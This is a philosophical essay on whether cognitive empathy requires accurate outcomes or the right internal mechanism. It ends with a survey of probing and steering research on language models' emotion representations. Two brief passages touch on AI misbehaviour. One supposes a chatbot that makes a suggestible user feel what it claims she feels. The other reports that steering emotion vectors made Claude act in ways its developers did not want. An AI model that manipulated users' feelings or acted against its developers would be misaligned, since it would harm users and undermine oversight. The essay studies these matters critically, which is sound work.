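Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, explains such cases by luck, by which he means that things could easily have gone otherwise. He thinks knowledge requires safety, which roughly means that the person could not easily have formed a false belief on the same basis. In one example, a farmer sees a hairy dog that looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is right, because a real sheep is standing out of sight behind the dog. But the sheep could easily have wandered off, and the farmer would still have believed there was one in the field.

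The random picker's answer is clearly unsafe. So is the word spotter's, because people often write "I mean it" when they are delighted for someone. The competition rule is harder to judge. Mara wanted the job so badly that she could not easily have been anything but disappointed, so in that sense the rule could not easily have been wrong about her. However, Pritchard treats a belief as unsafe if the same basis could easily have produced a false one, even about another matter. He imagines someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe a mathematical statement. If the statement is true, it could not have been false, but the coin could easily have led her to believe a different statement that is false. Similarly, someone could easily have applied the competition rule to one of the twenty applicants who were not mostly disappointed, so by this standard its answer about Mara is unsafe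 too.

Pritchard thinks a belief can be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false, without being knowledge. He imagines a helpful demon who changes the facts to fit whatever a person believes. Her beliefs are safe, but she deserves no credit for their truth. A chatbot could be accurate in a similar way. If it told a suggestible user that she was disappointed, and this made her feel disappointed, her own report would confirm the answer every time. The chatbot's accuracy would come from its influence on her, so it would not show that the chatbot understood her.

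Safety may also be too strict a requirement for understanding another person. Suppose a perceptive colleague notices Mara's strained smile and correctly concludes that she is disappointed. Unknown to him, several people in the office had planned to fake disappointment that day as a joke, but called it off at the last minute. He could easily have been fooled, so his belief is unsafe. Pritchard would deny that the colleague knows how Mara feels, but he accepts that success in cases like this can still be the person's own achievement. It would be odd to say that the cancelled joke kept the colleague from understanding Mara.

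#### Sosa on success through competence

The philosopher Ernest Sosa's account fits the colleague better. Sosa calls a belief accurate if it is true, adroit if it manifests competence, and apt if it is "true because competent" (quoted in Kvanvig, 2010, *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology*). He compares beliefs with an archer's shots. A beginner who hits the target by luck makes an accurate shot that is not adroit. A skilled archer's shot can be accurate and adroit but still not apt, if one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back.

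The colleague's judgement about the smile is apt because he is right through his skill at reading people. If Mara had been frowning at a message about a cancelled train, he would not deserve credit for being right. His inference would still be skilled, and she would still be disappointed about the job, but his skill would not explain why he was right.

The random picker's answer is merely accurate. The other two systems show why the kind of competence matters. In 3:16 AM's interview *The Virtue Epistemologist*, Sosa says that an attempt is apt if its success manifests the "pertinent competence". Hans was competent at watching heads rather than at arithmetic, and the word spotter is competent at finding a string of letters rather than at inferring feelings. The competition rule does contain a little knowledge about people. Its answer would be apt if the question were how losers usually feel,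 but the question was about Mara.

Sosa's distinction is a problem for the outcome-based account, because aptness depends on how a perceiver came to be right. Two perceivers can give the same accurate answers when only one of them is right through competence at understanding people. A defender of that account who wants to exclude the random picker without considering its inner workings needs a different standard.

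### Requiring reliability

The obvious standard is reliability. On this version of the outcome-based account, a perceiver has cognitive empathy if its method of answering questions about feelings is accurate often enough. A single correct answer shows cognitive empathy only if a reliable method produced it. The account is still outcome-based because the only thing that matters about the method is how often it gives the right answer.

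The repair follows the theory of justified belief in Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman noticed that the ways of forming beliefs that people regard as faulty, such as guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation, often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He proposed that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, even if the person who holds it doesn't know that the process is reliable and can't defend the belief. He added that the process need not be perfect, and that ordinary thinking does not specify how reliable it has to be.

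The random picker now gets no credit for Mara, because it is wrong nine times out of ten. The competition rule is right 80 per cent of the time about people who lost a job to a friend, which may or may not be enough. The word spotter's reliability depends on the messages it receives. If a test designer happened to write "mean" into most of the unhappy messages and none of the happy ones, the word spotter would be very reliable on that test. Goldman considers a similar problem, in which a benevolent demon makes wishful thinking come true. One of his suggestions is to count only how a process performs when nobody has arranged conditions to match the beliefs. A defender could likewise count only messages that people wrote for reasons of their own. This would exclude accidents of test design, but the word spotter could still get credit for using a cue that works in ordinary life.

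#### Reliable over which cases?

How reliable a process is depends on which cases are counted. Goldman saw this difficulty himself, and philosophers call it the generality problem. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, illustrate it with Smith, who looks out of her window and correctly believes that there is a maple tree nearby. Her process can be described as seeing, as identifying a tree by the shape of a leaf, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). All three descriptions are true, but identifying trees by their leaves is very reliable, while identifying trees behind solid obstructions usually is not. Goldman's theory can't be applied to her belief without a way to decide which description matters.

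The competition rule has the same problem. Suppose that of the hundred people who lost a job to a friend, 82 had wanted the job, and that 78 of those 82 were mostly disappointed, as were 2 of the other 18. The rule is then 80 per cent reliable for the whole group, 95 per cent for those who wanted the job and 11 per cent for those who did not. Mara belongs to the first two groups. If we count only messages with exactly her words and her history, the rule is right every time.

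Conee and Feldman require a solution to be a general principle, because otherwise anyone can choose the description that gives the desired verdict in each case. They consider descriptions from common sense and from psychology, and conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak". A defender of the outcome-based account has an easier task in one respect, because cognitive empathy can be limited to certain people and situations. She can name the cases in her claim, for example by saying that a system understands written messages from people who lost a job they wanted. She should choose the cases before she sees the scores, because otherwise she can make almost any system look good.

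She can also require the cases to include people in the same situation who feel differently. The competition rule is right about all 80 of the people who were mostly disappointed and about none of the other 20. If both groups count equally, its average accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss. This requirement excludes the competition rule without assuming anything about how a perceiver should think.

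It is less effective against a shortcut that accompanies the feeling itself. Conee and Feldman describe two people who recognise an elm from the notches on its leaves. Smith knows what elm leaves look like. Jones believes that nine is the magic number for elms, so he counts the notches, divides by six and gets nine. In their example, only elms have that number of notches. If we describe the process narrowly, as going from those notches to the belief that the tree is an elm, both people are perfectly reliable, although Jones's reasoning is nonsense.

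The word spotter could be in Jones's position. People tend to add "I mean it" when they expect to be doubted, so the word "mean" may be a real sign of disappointment in messages of congratulation. A perceptive friend reacts to the word because she sees why Mara needed to reassure her, while the word spotter reacts because people call unkind bosses "mean". The two could be equally accurate if we count only messages of congratulation.

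A defender of the reliability version can widen the class of cases until the bad reason produces errors. The sentence "I got it! I mean, wow" would expose the word spotter, and a questioner who did not know the answer exposed Hans. This is good advice for test designers, and it makes the reliability version much stronger than counting correct answers. But it only helps if the bad reason leads to errors somewhere in the wider class. If it never does, the defender has to say that the system understands people, however strange its method, which is much harder to accept than denying credit to the random picker.

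### Is it a shortcut to rely on what most people feel?

The competition rule relies on a base rate, the proportion of people in a given situation who feel a certain way. People rely on base rates too. Someone who hears only that Mara lost a job to a friend will probably assume she is disappointed, and few would call that a trick.

One answer is that using knowledge of people in general is a legitimate part of cognitive empathy. A perceiver without it could not theorise, and would not know what to make of "I mean it". Goldman's theory supports this answer, provided that the knowledge comes from varied experience. He points out that a varied sample justifies a belief about a population better than a narrow one does. A careers adviser who has met hundreds of rejected applicants from many trades has good reason to expect disappointment, much more than someone who generalises from himself and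 two friends. Cronbach showed that guessing the average also keeps a perceiver's errors small when he has little information about an individual.

The opposite answer is that a base rate contains no information about Mara in particular. In Pritchard's lottery example, a ticket holder cannot know from the odds alone that her ticket has lost, however long they are. She can know it by reading the result in a reliable newspaper, even if a misprint is more likely than a win. Pritchard's explanation is that a win is always a close possibility, since only a few balls would have to fall differently. The newspaper, unlike the odds, also reports what happened in this draw. In the same way, Mara's message depends on how she feels, while the proportion of disappointed applicants would be the same whatever she felt. If 99 per cent of losers were disappointed, the competition rule would be right more often,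 but its answer about Mara would still not depend on how she felt.

Not all philosophers accept Pritchard's explanation. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) argues that considering close possibilities has no advantage over considering how probable the evidence makes a belief. If that is right, a strong enough base rate might be as good as any other evidence. Even so, the base rate would be a poor reason to ignore better evidence about Mara.

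The answers are compatible if an inference starts from a base rate. Suppose a perceiver starts with the base rate of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, that an applicant is mostly disappointed. He then reads a message in which she tells her sister that she applied only to please their father. If such remarks are twenty times as common among applicants who are not mostly disappointed, he should divide the odds by 20, which gives 1 to 5, or a probability of about 17 per cent. The competition rule would still give the answer "disappointed", and its fault is that nothing an applicant writes can change that answer. The perceiver uses the same general knowledge but revises his estimate in response to what she writes. If Mara did want the job and her messages agree with that, the perceiver and the rule will both give the answer "disappointed".

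## The mechanism-based account of cognitive empathy

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass even the widest range of test cases but that he thought would understand nothing.

### Block's machine

Block starts with every conversation that two people could type in an hour, alternating sentences. English has a finite number of words, so the number of these conversations is enormous but finite. A very large team of programmers picks out the ones in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, and stores them on tape. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might base them on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the user types another, the machine repeats the search with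 all three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of a matching conversation.

Suppose a user describes Mara's situation, quotes her message and asks what she feels. The machine prints, "Mostly disappointed, and a little pleased for her friend." If the user adds that Mara applied only to please her father, the machine finds a stored conversation containing that remark and prints, "Then I expect she is relieved." The machine only matches sentences and copies out the next one, and Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any understanding of Mara belongs to the programmers, who thought about a person in her position and chose the reply.

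Block's subject is intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason. His argument carries over to cognitive empathy as follows:

1. A machine that looks up stored replies could answer any question about people's feelings as well as a perceptive person would.
2. Such a machine would not understand anyone's feelings.
3. So the ability to answer such questions well is not enough for cognitive empathy.
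4. So whether a perceiver has cognitive empathy depends partly on how it produces its answers.

The argument concerns every question the machine could answer, including those nobody ever asks. Adding more test cases therefore doesn't help defend the outcome-based account, because the machine would pass those too.

#### Whether such a machine could exist

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself calculates how many conversations it would have to store. He starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and assumes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Even if the machine stored only one reply to each thing the user might say, it would still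 need about 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations to handle 50 sentences from the user. Shieber (2014), in *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines*, calculates how long such a machine could keep up a conversation, given the physical limits on storing and transmitting information. His answer, as summarised in his blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), is no more than a few seconds.

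Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a view about what intelligence is. His reply works against someone who defines cognitive empathy as accuracy, but is much weaker against someone who treats accuracy as evidence of it. If Shieber's calculation is right, a system that talks sensibly about Mara for an hour cannot be looking up whole conversations, so its answers are some evidence of how it works.

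They do not rule out every poor method. Block suggests that a machine could combine a small stock of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program might ask what else came to mind when the user thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. A machine that combined these methods would not have to be perfect, since people also misread sentences and lose interest in long conversations.

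#### Other replies to Block

A defender of the outcome-based account could add a condition, for example that the system must not work by exhaustive lookup. Block points out that this concedes his conclusion, because the condition concerns what happens inside the machine. He also describes a machine that computes the movements of every particle in a person's body and so produces the replies that person would give. He thinks it would not be intelligent either. This example is less persuasive, because the machine would reproduce everything that happens in the person's brain, including whatever her understanding consists of.

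Another option is to deny the second premise. Perhaps the machine seems stupid only because people picture a filing cabinet, and nobody's intuitions are reliable about a store with more entries than the universe has particles. Block's best answer is a smaller case. A man plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant against both, but he is only copying each one's moves against the other. People who find this out stop calling him a genius because they have learned that the skill was someone else's, not because they have changed what they mean by the word.

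Block does not think this argument applies to every machine, even though every machine owes its abilities to people. If engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own although her parents did much to produce it. So learning from human writing does not by itself put a language model in the same position as the machine with the tape.

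Block's argument excludes at least one kind of process and leaves open how many others are good enough for intelligence. He imagines that people trade with Martians and enjoy their films, then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from human ones. He says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. He also says that the lookup machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, but admits that he cannot say much about what this richness is. A mechanism-based account of cognitive empathy has to be more specific about which processes qualify.

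### Three versions of the account

The strictest version requires simulation that draws on the perceiver's own feelings. Its best-known source is Alvin Goldman, though his theory of justified belief supports the opposing side's reliability requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) divides his model of simulation into three stages. A colleague's mind first imitates Mara's disappointment, he then recognises the imitation as disappointment, and finally he judges that she feels it. Goldman holds that only this judgement attributes a feeling to her, and that the simulation helps to cause the judgement.

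The philosopher Amy Coplan is stricter about whose situation the perceiver imagines. According to Harrelson's *Intention and empathy* (2020), she warns against confusing empathy with imagining oneself in the other person's place, and insists that the perceiver keep self and other distinct. If a colleague would be furious to lose a job to a friend, and asks only how he would feel, he will think that Mara is furious. Coplan would have him imagine the loss as Mara experiences it.

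Goldman offers his model as a theory of how people often understand one another, and he declines to say how often. The claim that cognitive empathy requires simulation is stronger than his.

The weakest version of the account requires only that the perceiver represent the feeling, through an internal state that stands for the feeling and leads to the answer. The word spotter probably meets this requirement. Before it prints "disappointed", it computes a score for that word, and high scores went with disappointment in the messages it learned from. If the score counts as a representation, then representing a feeling is not enough to understand a person.

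Between these lies a version that accepts any process that models how the situation looks to the target. A perceiver may do this by simulation, by theorising or by a mixture. The three versions give different verdicts on four perceivers who all say that Mara is disappointed:

| Perceiver | Must simulate with own feelings | Must model the target's view | Must represent the feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
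| A colleague who imagines the loss as Mara experiences it | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A careers adviser who reasons from what he knows about Mara | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The word spotter | Fails | Fails | Probably passes |
| Block's machine | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |

Block's machine probably fails even the weakest test because it treats "disappointed" like any other string of letters on the tape. It has no state that stands for disappointment across different conversations.

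### What modelling Mara's view requires

The middle version needs a clearer statement of what a perceiver has to do. Four requirements seem reasonable:

- It represents the feeling.
- It assigns the feeling to the right person.
- It derives the feeling from that person's beliefs, aims and situation.
- It uses the result in producing its answer.

To represent Mara's disappointment, a perceiver needs a state that differs from its states for anger and sadness and does not depend on a particular word. The same state should occur when another applicant writes that she is "gutted" and when the writer names no feeling, as in Mara's message. The perceiver also has to represent the small pleasure Mara feels at the same time.

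In the story, Mara is disappointed and the friend is delighted. A system might detect both feelings without keeping track of who has which. It could then give Mara's feeling when asked about the friend.

Deriving the feeling is the most demanding requirement. Mara wanted the job, believes the decision is final and fair, and cares about her friend. These facts explain why she is disappointed, why she is not angry with the panel and why she wrote a kind message. If she came to believe the panel had cheated, the perceiver should expect anger. If she had hoped to be turned down, it should expect relief. It should not change its answer just because she wrote "truly" instead of "I mean it". The word spotter fails because it responds to the wording, and the competition rule fails because it uses Mara's situation but not what she wanted or believed.

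The last requirement, that the estimate produce the answer, is easy to overlook. Suppose a system estimates Mara's feelings well, but its answer comes from a separate rule that prints "disappointed" whenever someone loses a competition. The system would have given the same answer if its estimate had been "relieved". A person whose answer didn't come from their estimate might still understand Mara. A colleague who has worked out how she feels, but absent-mindedly repeats what someone else has just said about her, can show his understanding later by taking her to lunch. If a system's estimate never affects anything it does, there is little reason to say that the system understands her.

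These requirements concern how a system produces its answers, not only whether the answers are right. Block's machine would change its answer from "disappointed" to "relieved" at the right moment, but only because its programmers had stored both replies. It would derive neither from Mara's aims. In practice, changing the details of a story is still a good way to test whether a machine derives its answers, because no real machine could store a reply to every possible change.

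A perceiver can also meet the requirements to different degrees. One who knows nothing about Mara's aims can meet the third requirement only slightly, by starting from the base rate and being ready to use her aims if he learns them.

### People unlike oneself

The requirement to simulate is a serious problem even when the perceiver is human. Spaulding argues that simulation is accurate only when the perceiver and the target are relatively similar. To simulate Snowden successfully, a person would have to value privacy as he did, rank it above safety and weigh the risk of a treason charge against the reward of exposing the spying programmes in the same way. Someone with different values would mainly learn how they would have reacted themselves.

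People do not always notice when they are in this position. They project their own states of mind mainly onto members of their own group, as the smokers and non-smokers did, and Spaulding points out that who counts as a member changes with the context. A runner may feel she has much in common with another runner at a race but very little during an argument about politics. People who overestimate similarity may assume that others share their opinions or know what they know. If Mara's friend has heard that a second post will open next month, she may forget that Mara has not and wonder why Mara is so disappointed.

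Theorising does not depend on such similarity, so Spaulding thinks it is the better method when the target differs from the perceiver in relevant ways, or when the perceiver wants to keep his own outlook from influencing the result. She cites evidence that people search more deliberately for information about someone when the stakes are high, the situation is unusual or they will have to answer for their judgement. An example is a hiring committee trying to work out whether a candidate will accept an offer. But theorising takes effort and is hard to do while distracted. When the target is similar to the perceiver, simulation often gives an equally good answer with less effort.

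If cognitive empathy required simulation, people would lack it in many cases where they take the most care to understand someone unlike themselves, which is a strong reason to reject the requirement.

Ratcliffe, in *Empathy without Simulation*, reports a further argument from the philosopher Peter Goldie. Moods and habits of character often affect people partly because they go unnoticed. Suppose Mara is a pessimist who takes every rejection as proof that she will never succeed, without realising that this is a habit. A colleague who does not know about the habit will leave it out when he simulates her thinking. One who does know about it cannot reproduce its unnoticed influence in his own mind, but he can still understand her by reasoning about its effects. Ratcliffe adds the case of psychiatric patients to whom other people seem dead. A therapist who recreated that experience in herself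 would lose the sense of the patient as a person that she needed.

#### Whether the account favours human-like minds

Critics may also object that requiring simulation favours minds like ours. They might describe a Martian who has never been disappointed, because Martians do not form hopes about particular outcomes. She has spent years learning how people form such hopes, and can explain Mara's message and predict how Mara will behave at the friend's leaving party. Denying that the Martian understands Mara looks like the chauvinism that Block described.

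A defender of the requirement can reply that it applies to processes rather than species, so a Martian or a machine with feelings sufficiently like Mara's could meet it. But the Martian who has never been disappointed is much like Tomas, who understood Ruth's grief well without knowing how grief feels.

Someone could raise the same objection against the middle version, since beliefs and aims are terms that people use for one another, and a machine could perhaps predict feelings using categories that no human has thought of. The best reply is that the requirement concerns the person whose feelings the machine infers. Mara's disappointment depends on what she wanted and what she thinks has happened. The machine can represent those facts in an unfamiliar way, but if nothing in it corresponds to them, it has missed the reasons for her feeling.

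### Whether simulation is a form of theorising

Spaulding describes another problem for simulation, called the threat of collapse. People can theorise unconsciously, so they may use a theory of other minds that they cannot state. On one view of this tacit knowledge, a person knows a theory if the steps in her thinking correspond to the steps by which the theory reaches its conclusions. Suppose that Mara's colleague imagines wanting the job and believing that his friend got it, and then feels disappointed. His mind also responds in regular ways to many other combinations of desires and beliefs, so it follows generalisations about how people with those desires and beliefs feel. On this view, he tacitly knows those generalisations. Simulation would then be a way of theorising, and nobody could tell the two apart by their predictions.

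The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes one reply to Susan Hurley, who holds that simulation reuses a mechanism whose main job is something else. People see with their visual system and can use it again to picture what someone else is looking at. The encyclopedia contrasts this with an imaginary super-reasoner, Rosanna, who knows so much about vision that she can produce a mental image of a yellow banana by reasoning alone. Her image may resemble another person's experience of a banana, but she has not simulated that experience because she has not reused her visual system. Goldman objected that reuse is not enough either. Someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at a banana is reusing his visual system but is not simulating her experience. The encyclopedia therefore requires both that the simulated state resemble the target's state and that it come from reusing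 the same type of mechanism.

Spaulding's *Simulation Theory* uses a distinction from Justin Fisher to separate simulation from theorising. A working model rocket helps to predict how a real one will fly only if its parts and their relations match those of the real rocket. A calculator gives the same sum as a person without matching the details of how she adds. Spaulding thinks simulation has to be like the model rocket, because theorising can also reach the same result as another person's thinking, sometimes by steps that happen to resemble hers. Simulation and theorising can give different results when the perceiver's own reactions are unusual. A colleague who never minds losing will misjudge Mara's feelings if he simulates her, but may judge them correctly if he reasons about her.

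If these replies succeed, a language model can simulate Mara's disappointment only by reusing a process that produces disappointment, or something very like it, in the model itself. A model without such a process is closer to the calculator. If the replies fail, simulation is one kind of theorising, and there is no reason to accept it while excluding the other kinds. The middle version accepts both simulation and other kinds of theorising, so it does not depend on whether the replies succeed.

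### Mixed human methods

A third objection is that people use such a mix of methods themselves that there may be no single process to require. Spaulding describes an argument from Daniel Dennett that simulation cannot work alone. Many combinations of beliefs and desires could have led Mara to write "Congratulations, I mean it." She might be disappointed and kind, delighted but used to people doubting her, or indifferent and polite. A colleague can imagine himself writing the message in each of these states, but that gives him no reason to prefer one or to stop looking for more, so he has to use what he knows about Mara.

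Theorising may also need help from simulation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a boy called Jimmy is happy every time he finds a dollar. Anyone who knows this and hears that he has just found one can infer that he is happy, without simulating anything. But Jimmy might not be happy if he had just watched his grandmother drop the money. The encyclopedia suggests that people may notice such exceptions by putting themselves in his place, even when they seem to be applying a rule.

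Spaulding argues that people also understand others less well because they want to reduce anxiety, protect their self-esteem and confirm their view of the world. That may be why Mara's friend would rather take the congratulations at face value.

This evidence counts against an account that requires one pure method, but not against one that requires a perceiver to work from the target's beliefs, aims and situation. The second account doesn't require people to do this every time, since they can have a capacity without using it. A harder problem is that the boundary of cognitive empathy is vague. People often start with a rule of thumb and use what they know about the person only if something seems wrong, and nobody has shown how much of that knowledge they must use to qualify. A defender can accept that some perceivers are borderline cases and still hold that the word spotter is not one of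 them.

### The right process and the wrong feeling

Suppose a careful colleague considers how much Mara wanted the job, what she believes about the decision and how much she likes her friend, and concludes that she is disappointed. She is actually relieved, because a better employer made her an offer that morning, which she has told nobody about. The colleague is wrong even though his method meets all four requirements.

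He has not understood how Mara feels on this occasion, but he may well have the capacity for cognitive empathy. A skilled perceiver sometimes gets a feeling wrong, just as Sosa's skilled archer sometimes misses. That capacity is harder to attribute to someone who uses the method and is nearly always wrong. A newcomer to the office might sincerely believe that people are proud when a friend beats them. She would represent the feeling, attribute it to the right person, derive it from what Mara wants and believes, and respond accordingly. But because her theory of human beings is false, she would understand very few people. The four requirements are therefore not sufficient, and a mechanism-based account should also require a reasonable degree of accuracy.

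#### Harrelson on the unworried child

Harrelson denies that empathy always requires accuracy of this kind. In one of his examples, a parent is nervous on her child's behalf about the first day at school, because she knows things about school and life that the child does not. The child is not worried. Harrelson calls this surrogate empathy, and holds that the parent's feeling has to be appropriate to the child's situation but does not have to match anything the child currently feels. He argues that cognitive empathy does not need a matching representation either, since people empathise with persons rather than with their momentary states.

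His view correctly describes something people value. A friend who learns that the panel cheated Mara may be angry for her before she knows about it. But if the friend tells a colleague that Mara is angry, he is wrong, even if anger would be appropriate. Similarly, the parent understands what her child has reason to feel, and perhaps how he will feel when the school gate closes, but she understands his present state of mind only if she knows that he is calm. Surrogate empathy therefore does not show that cognitive empathy is possible without accuracy.

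Harrelson still requires some accuracy. His final definition requires the perceiver to separate facts about himself from facts about the other person, and to have a sound understanding of that person's values, beliefs, temperament and history. In another example, a middle-aged white teacher listens to a Black student describe how a classmate withdrew a party invitation because the classmate's parents did not want African Americans in their house. To empathise, the teacher has to set aside what he knows about being himself and let his knowledge of her shape what he imagines. Harrelson thinks the teacher can never do this completely, and that doing it well will take a lot of reading and listening. Seeing the event "through her eyes" means understanding how it fits into her life, not replaying what her eyes saw. This is close to deriving her feeling from her beliefs, aims and situation.

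#### Ratcliffe on openness to difference

Ratcliffe holds that empathy begins with openness to how another person's experience may differ from one's own. Once we suspend the usual assumption that others experience things as we do, we can explore the difference, mostly by listening and asking. Ratcliffe draws on accounts by therapists and doctors, who describe empathy as a process in which two people gradually clarify what one of them is going through. He thinks that simply realising that someone is unlike oneself in certain respects can be an empathic achievement.

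Ratcliffe gives the example of a man who lost a parent years ago and tells a newly bereaved person, "I know just how you feel; one of my parents died too." She may feel that he has not understood her at all, because he has put his own grief in place of hers. Ratcliffe adds in a note that even if someone projects his own experience onto another person, adjusts it and is reasonably accurate, he has not empathised with her unless he also has the right attitude.

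This is too strong a requirement for cognitive empathy, because it would exclude the rival who sees exactly what Mara feels and uses it to hurt her. Openness is not sufficient either. A colleague may set aside all his assumptions about Mara and listen patiently, yet still conclude that she is delighted. He has treated her well, and may have understood a little by noticing that she is unlike him, but he is wrong about how she feels.

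Ratcliffe's view helps more to explain how perceivers come to be right. In most tests, the perceiver gives one answer about one message and has no chance to discover that the target is unusual. The colleague who did not know about Mara's other offer could have asked, "How are you feeling about it?" If she told him, he would have to drop his first conclusion. He would then be accurate because he was open to her feeling differently than he expected. A chatbot could ask Mara the same question, but to understand her answer, it would still have to work out why a better offer made losing this job a relief.

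## What language models do internally when they infer a feeling

A chatbot may tell Mara that losing this job is a relief because she has a better offer. Researchers can't tell from the reply alone whether the chatbot inferred this from her situation, but they can also examine the calculations that produced it. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, and recalculates the lists in a series of steps called layers. These changing numbers are the model's internal activity. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, each list has 3,072 numbers and there are 28 layers. At each layer, a process called attention adds information from earlier words, so the list for the last word of Mara's message can carry information about the job and the friend.

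### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on this activity. They run the model on many texts labelled with feelings, record the activity at one layer, and use an automatic procedure to find weights that separate the labels. For each feeling, the probe multiplies every number *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

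The probe outputs the feeling with the highest score. Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, 3 and 1, and the constants were zero. With weights of 2 and −1, "disappointed" would score 5. With weights of −1 and 2, "delighted" would score −1, so the probe would output "disappointed".

A probe that does well on new texts shows that the activity contains information about feelings, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a colleague's notebook may record that Mara's interview was on a Tuesday, even though the day played no part in his conclusion that she is disappointed. The probe may also have learned part of the inference itself. If the activity only recorded which words a message contained, a probe could still learn to associate "mean" with disappointment, as the word spotter does.

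Steering tests whether the activity affects the model's answers. Researchers add a pattern to the activity while the model runs and check whether the output changes. In the two-number example, adding −2 and 3 changes the activity to 1 and 4, and the probe's scores become −2 for "disappointed" and 7 for "delighted". If the model's own answer about Mara also changes to "delighted", this kind of activity can influence its answers.

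Steering can mislead too. Steering too strongly may create activity that no real text would produce. A pattern that makes all gloomy words more probable could also change an answer to "sad" without affecting any estimate of how Mara feels. A related method, activation patching, copies activity from the model's run on one text into its run on another, so the copied activity at least comes from a real text.

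### How much a word count can do

*From Encoding to Generation* used probes to study Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its dataset had 4,000 short descriptions of emotional situations, 400 for each of ten feelings. The researchers trained the probes on 80 per cent of the descriptions and tested them on the rest. The best probe, at layer 11, correctly classified 63.6 per cent of the test descriptions by feeling, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

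The more useful comparison is with a classifier that used only word frequencies and no language model, giving more weight to words that were common in one description and rare in the others. It got 54.6 per cent of the 800 test descriptions right, or about 437, compared with about 509 for the probe. The classifier cannot distinguish "Mara beat her friend" from "her friend beat Mara", because the words are the same, yet it achieved most of the probe's advantage over guessing.

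Word frequencies work well here partly because many people name their feelings. In one description labelled "afraid", the writer "was scared" by a mountain lion, and in one labelled "grateful", she is "so thankful". The probe's extra nine points may not come from understanding the situation either. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text that "gutted" means something similar to "disappointed", but the word may not appear in the 3,200 descriptions used to train the word-frequency method.

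The small gap doesn't show that the model only counts words either. Some of the labels, such as "angry" and "furious", are so close that a perceptive reader would often choose the wrong one, which limits how much better any method could score. A better test would use descriptions with nearly the same words but different feelings.

The researchers also examined 200 replies that the model wrote to people's messages. While writing, it gave words related to the person's feeling 1.89 times as much attention as the other words in the message. The researchers point out that this does not show that those words shaped the reply, which they would have to test by intervening in the model.

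They also compared the activity for each message and reply with the pattern for the person's feeling. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average was 0.239 for the messages and 0.125 for the replies. The drop was largest for "furious" and "angry", while replies to grateful people matched gratitude more closely than the messages did. The lower average for replies is not clearly a failure of empathy, because a good reply to a furious person usually doesn't express fury.

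The preprint treats these replies as evidence about "affective empathy", by which it means a fitting response rather than the usual shared feeling. It defines cognitive empathy as identifying and encoding what another person feels, which is close to the weakest version of the mechanism-based account.

### Vectors for 171 feelings

In April 2026 Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a much larger study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for a vector, meaning a characteristic pattern of activity, for each of 171 feelings. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes their procedure:

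1. Claude wrote 12 short stories for each feeling on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. One topic was two friends who apply for the same job. The instructions told Claude to convey the feeling through actions, thoughts and circumstances without naming it or using a direct synonym.
2. The researchers recorded Claude's activity as it processed each story and averaged it, leaving out the opening words.
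3. They averaged the activity over all the stories about one feeling and subtracted the average over all 171 feelings. The remainder was the vector for that feeling.
4. They removed patterns that also varied a lot in unemotional dialogues, since these probably had nothing to do with feelings.

The list includes "relieved", "pleased" and "dispirited", but not "disappointed". The vectors differed mainly in valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Their positions on this dimension correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of the same words. Their positions on a second dimension, from calm to intense, correlated at 0.66 with people's ratings of arousal.

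According to Hollowell, the Anthropic team also reported that steering with emotion vectors could make Claude behave in ways its developers did not want. Steering a version of the model that had not yet been trained as an assistant changed its preferences. These results suggest the vectors affect what the model does. They are less direct evidence about cognitive empathy, because a vector could change Claude's own choices without contributing to its inferences about Mara.

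A vector for relief also doesn't indicate who is relieved. The team trained a separate probe to detect a character's lasting emotional state, but the passages that activated it most strongly had little emotional content. They suspected the probe had learned peculiarities of its training examples. They suggested that a model might track who feels what through combinations of patterns, or through information stored from earlier words.

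Anthropic studied its own model and did not release the study's code or stories. Independent researchers therefore cannot repeat the study exactly, though they can try the same procedure on other models.

### An independent replication

Hollowell, who works at the University of North Carolina and had no funding from Anthropic, applied the procedure to Gemma 2 27B, a model whose weights Google has published for anyone to examine. He chose the version that was trained only to predict text, with no further training as an assistant. He used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 205,200 new stories. He read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly conveyed the intended feeling, but nobody else checked his judgements.

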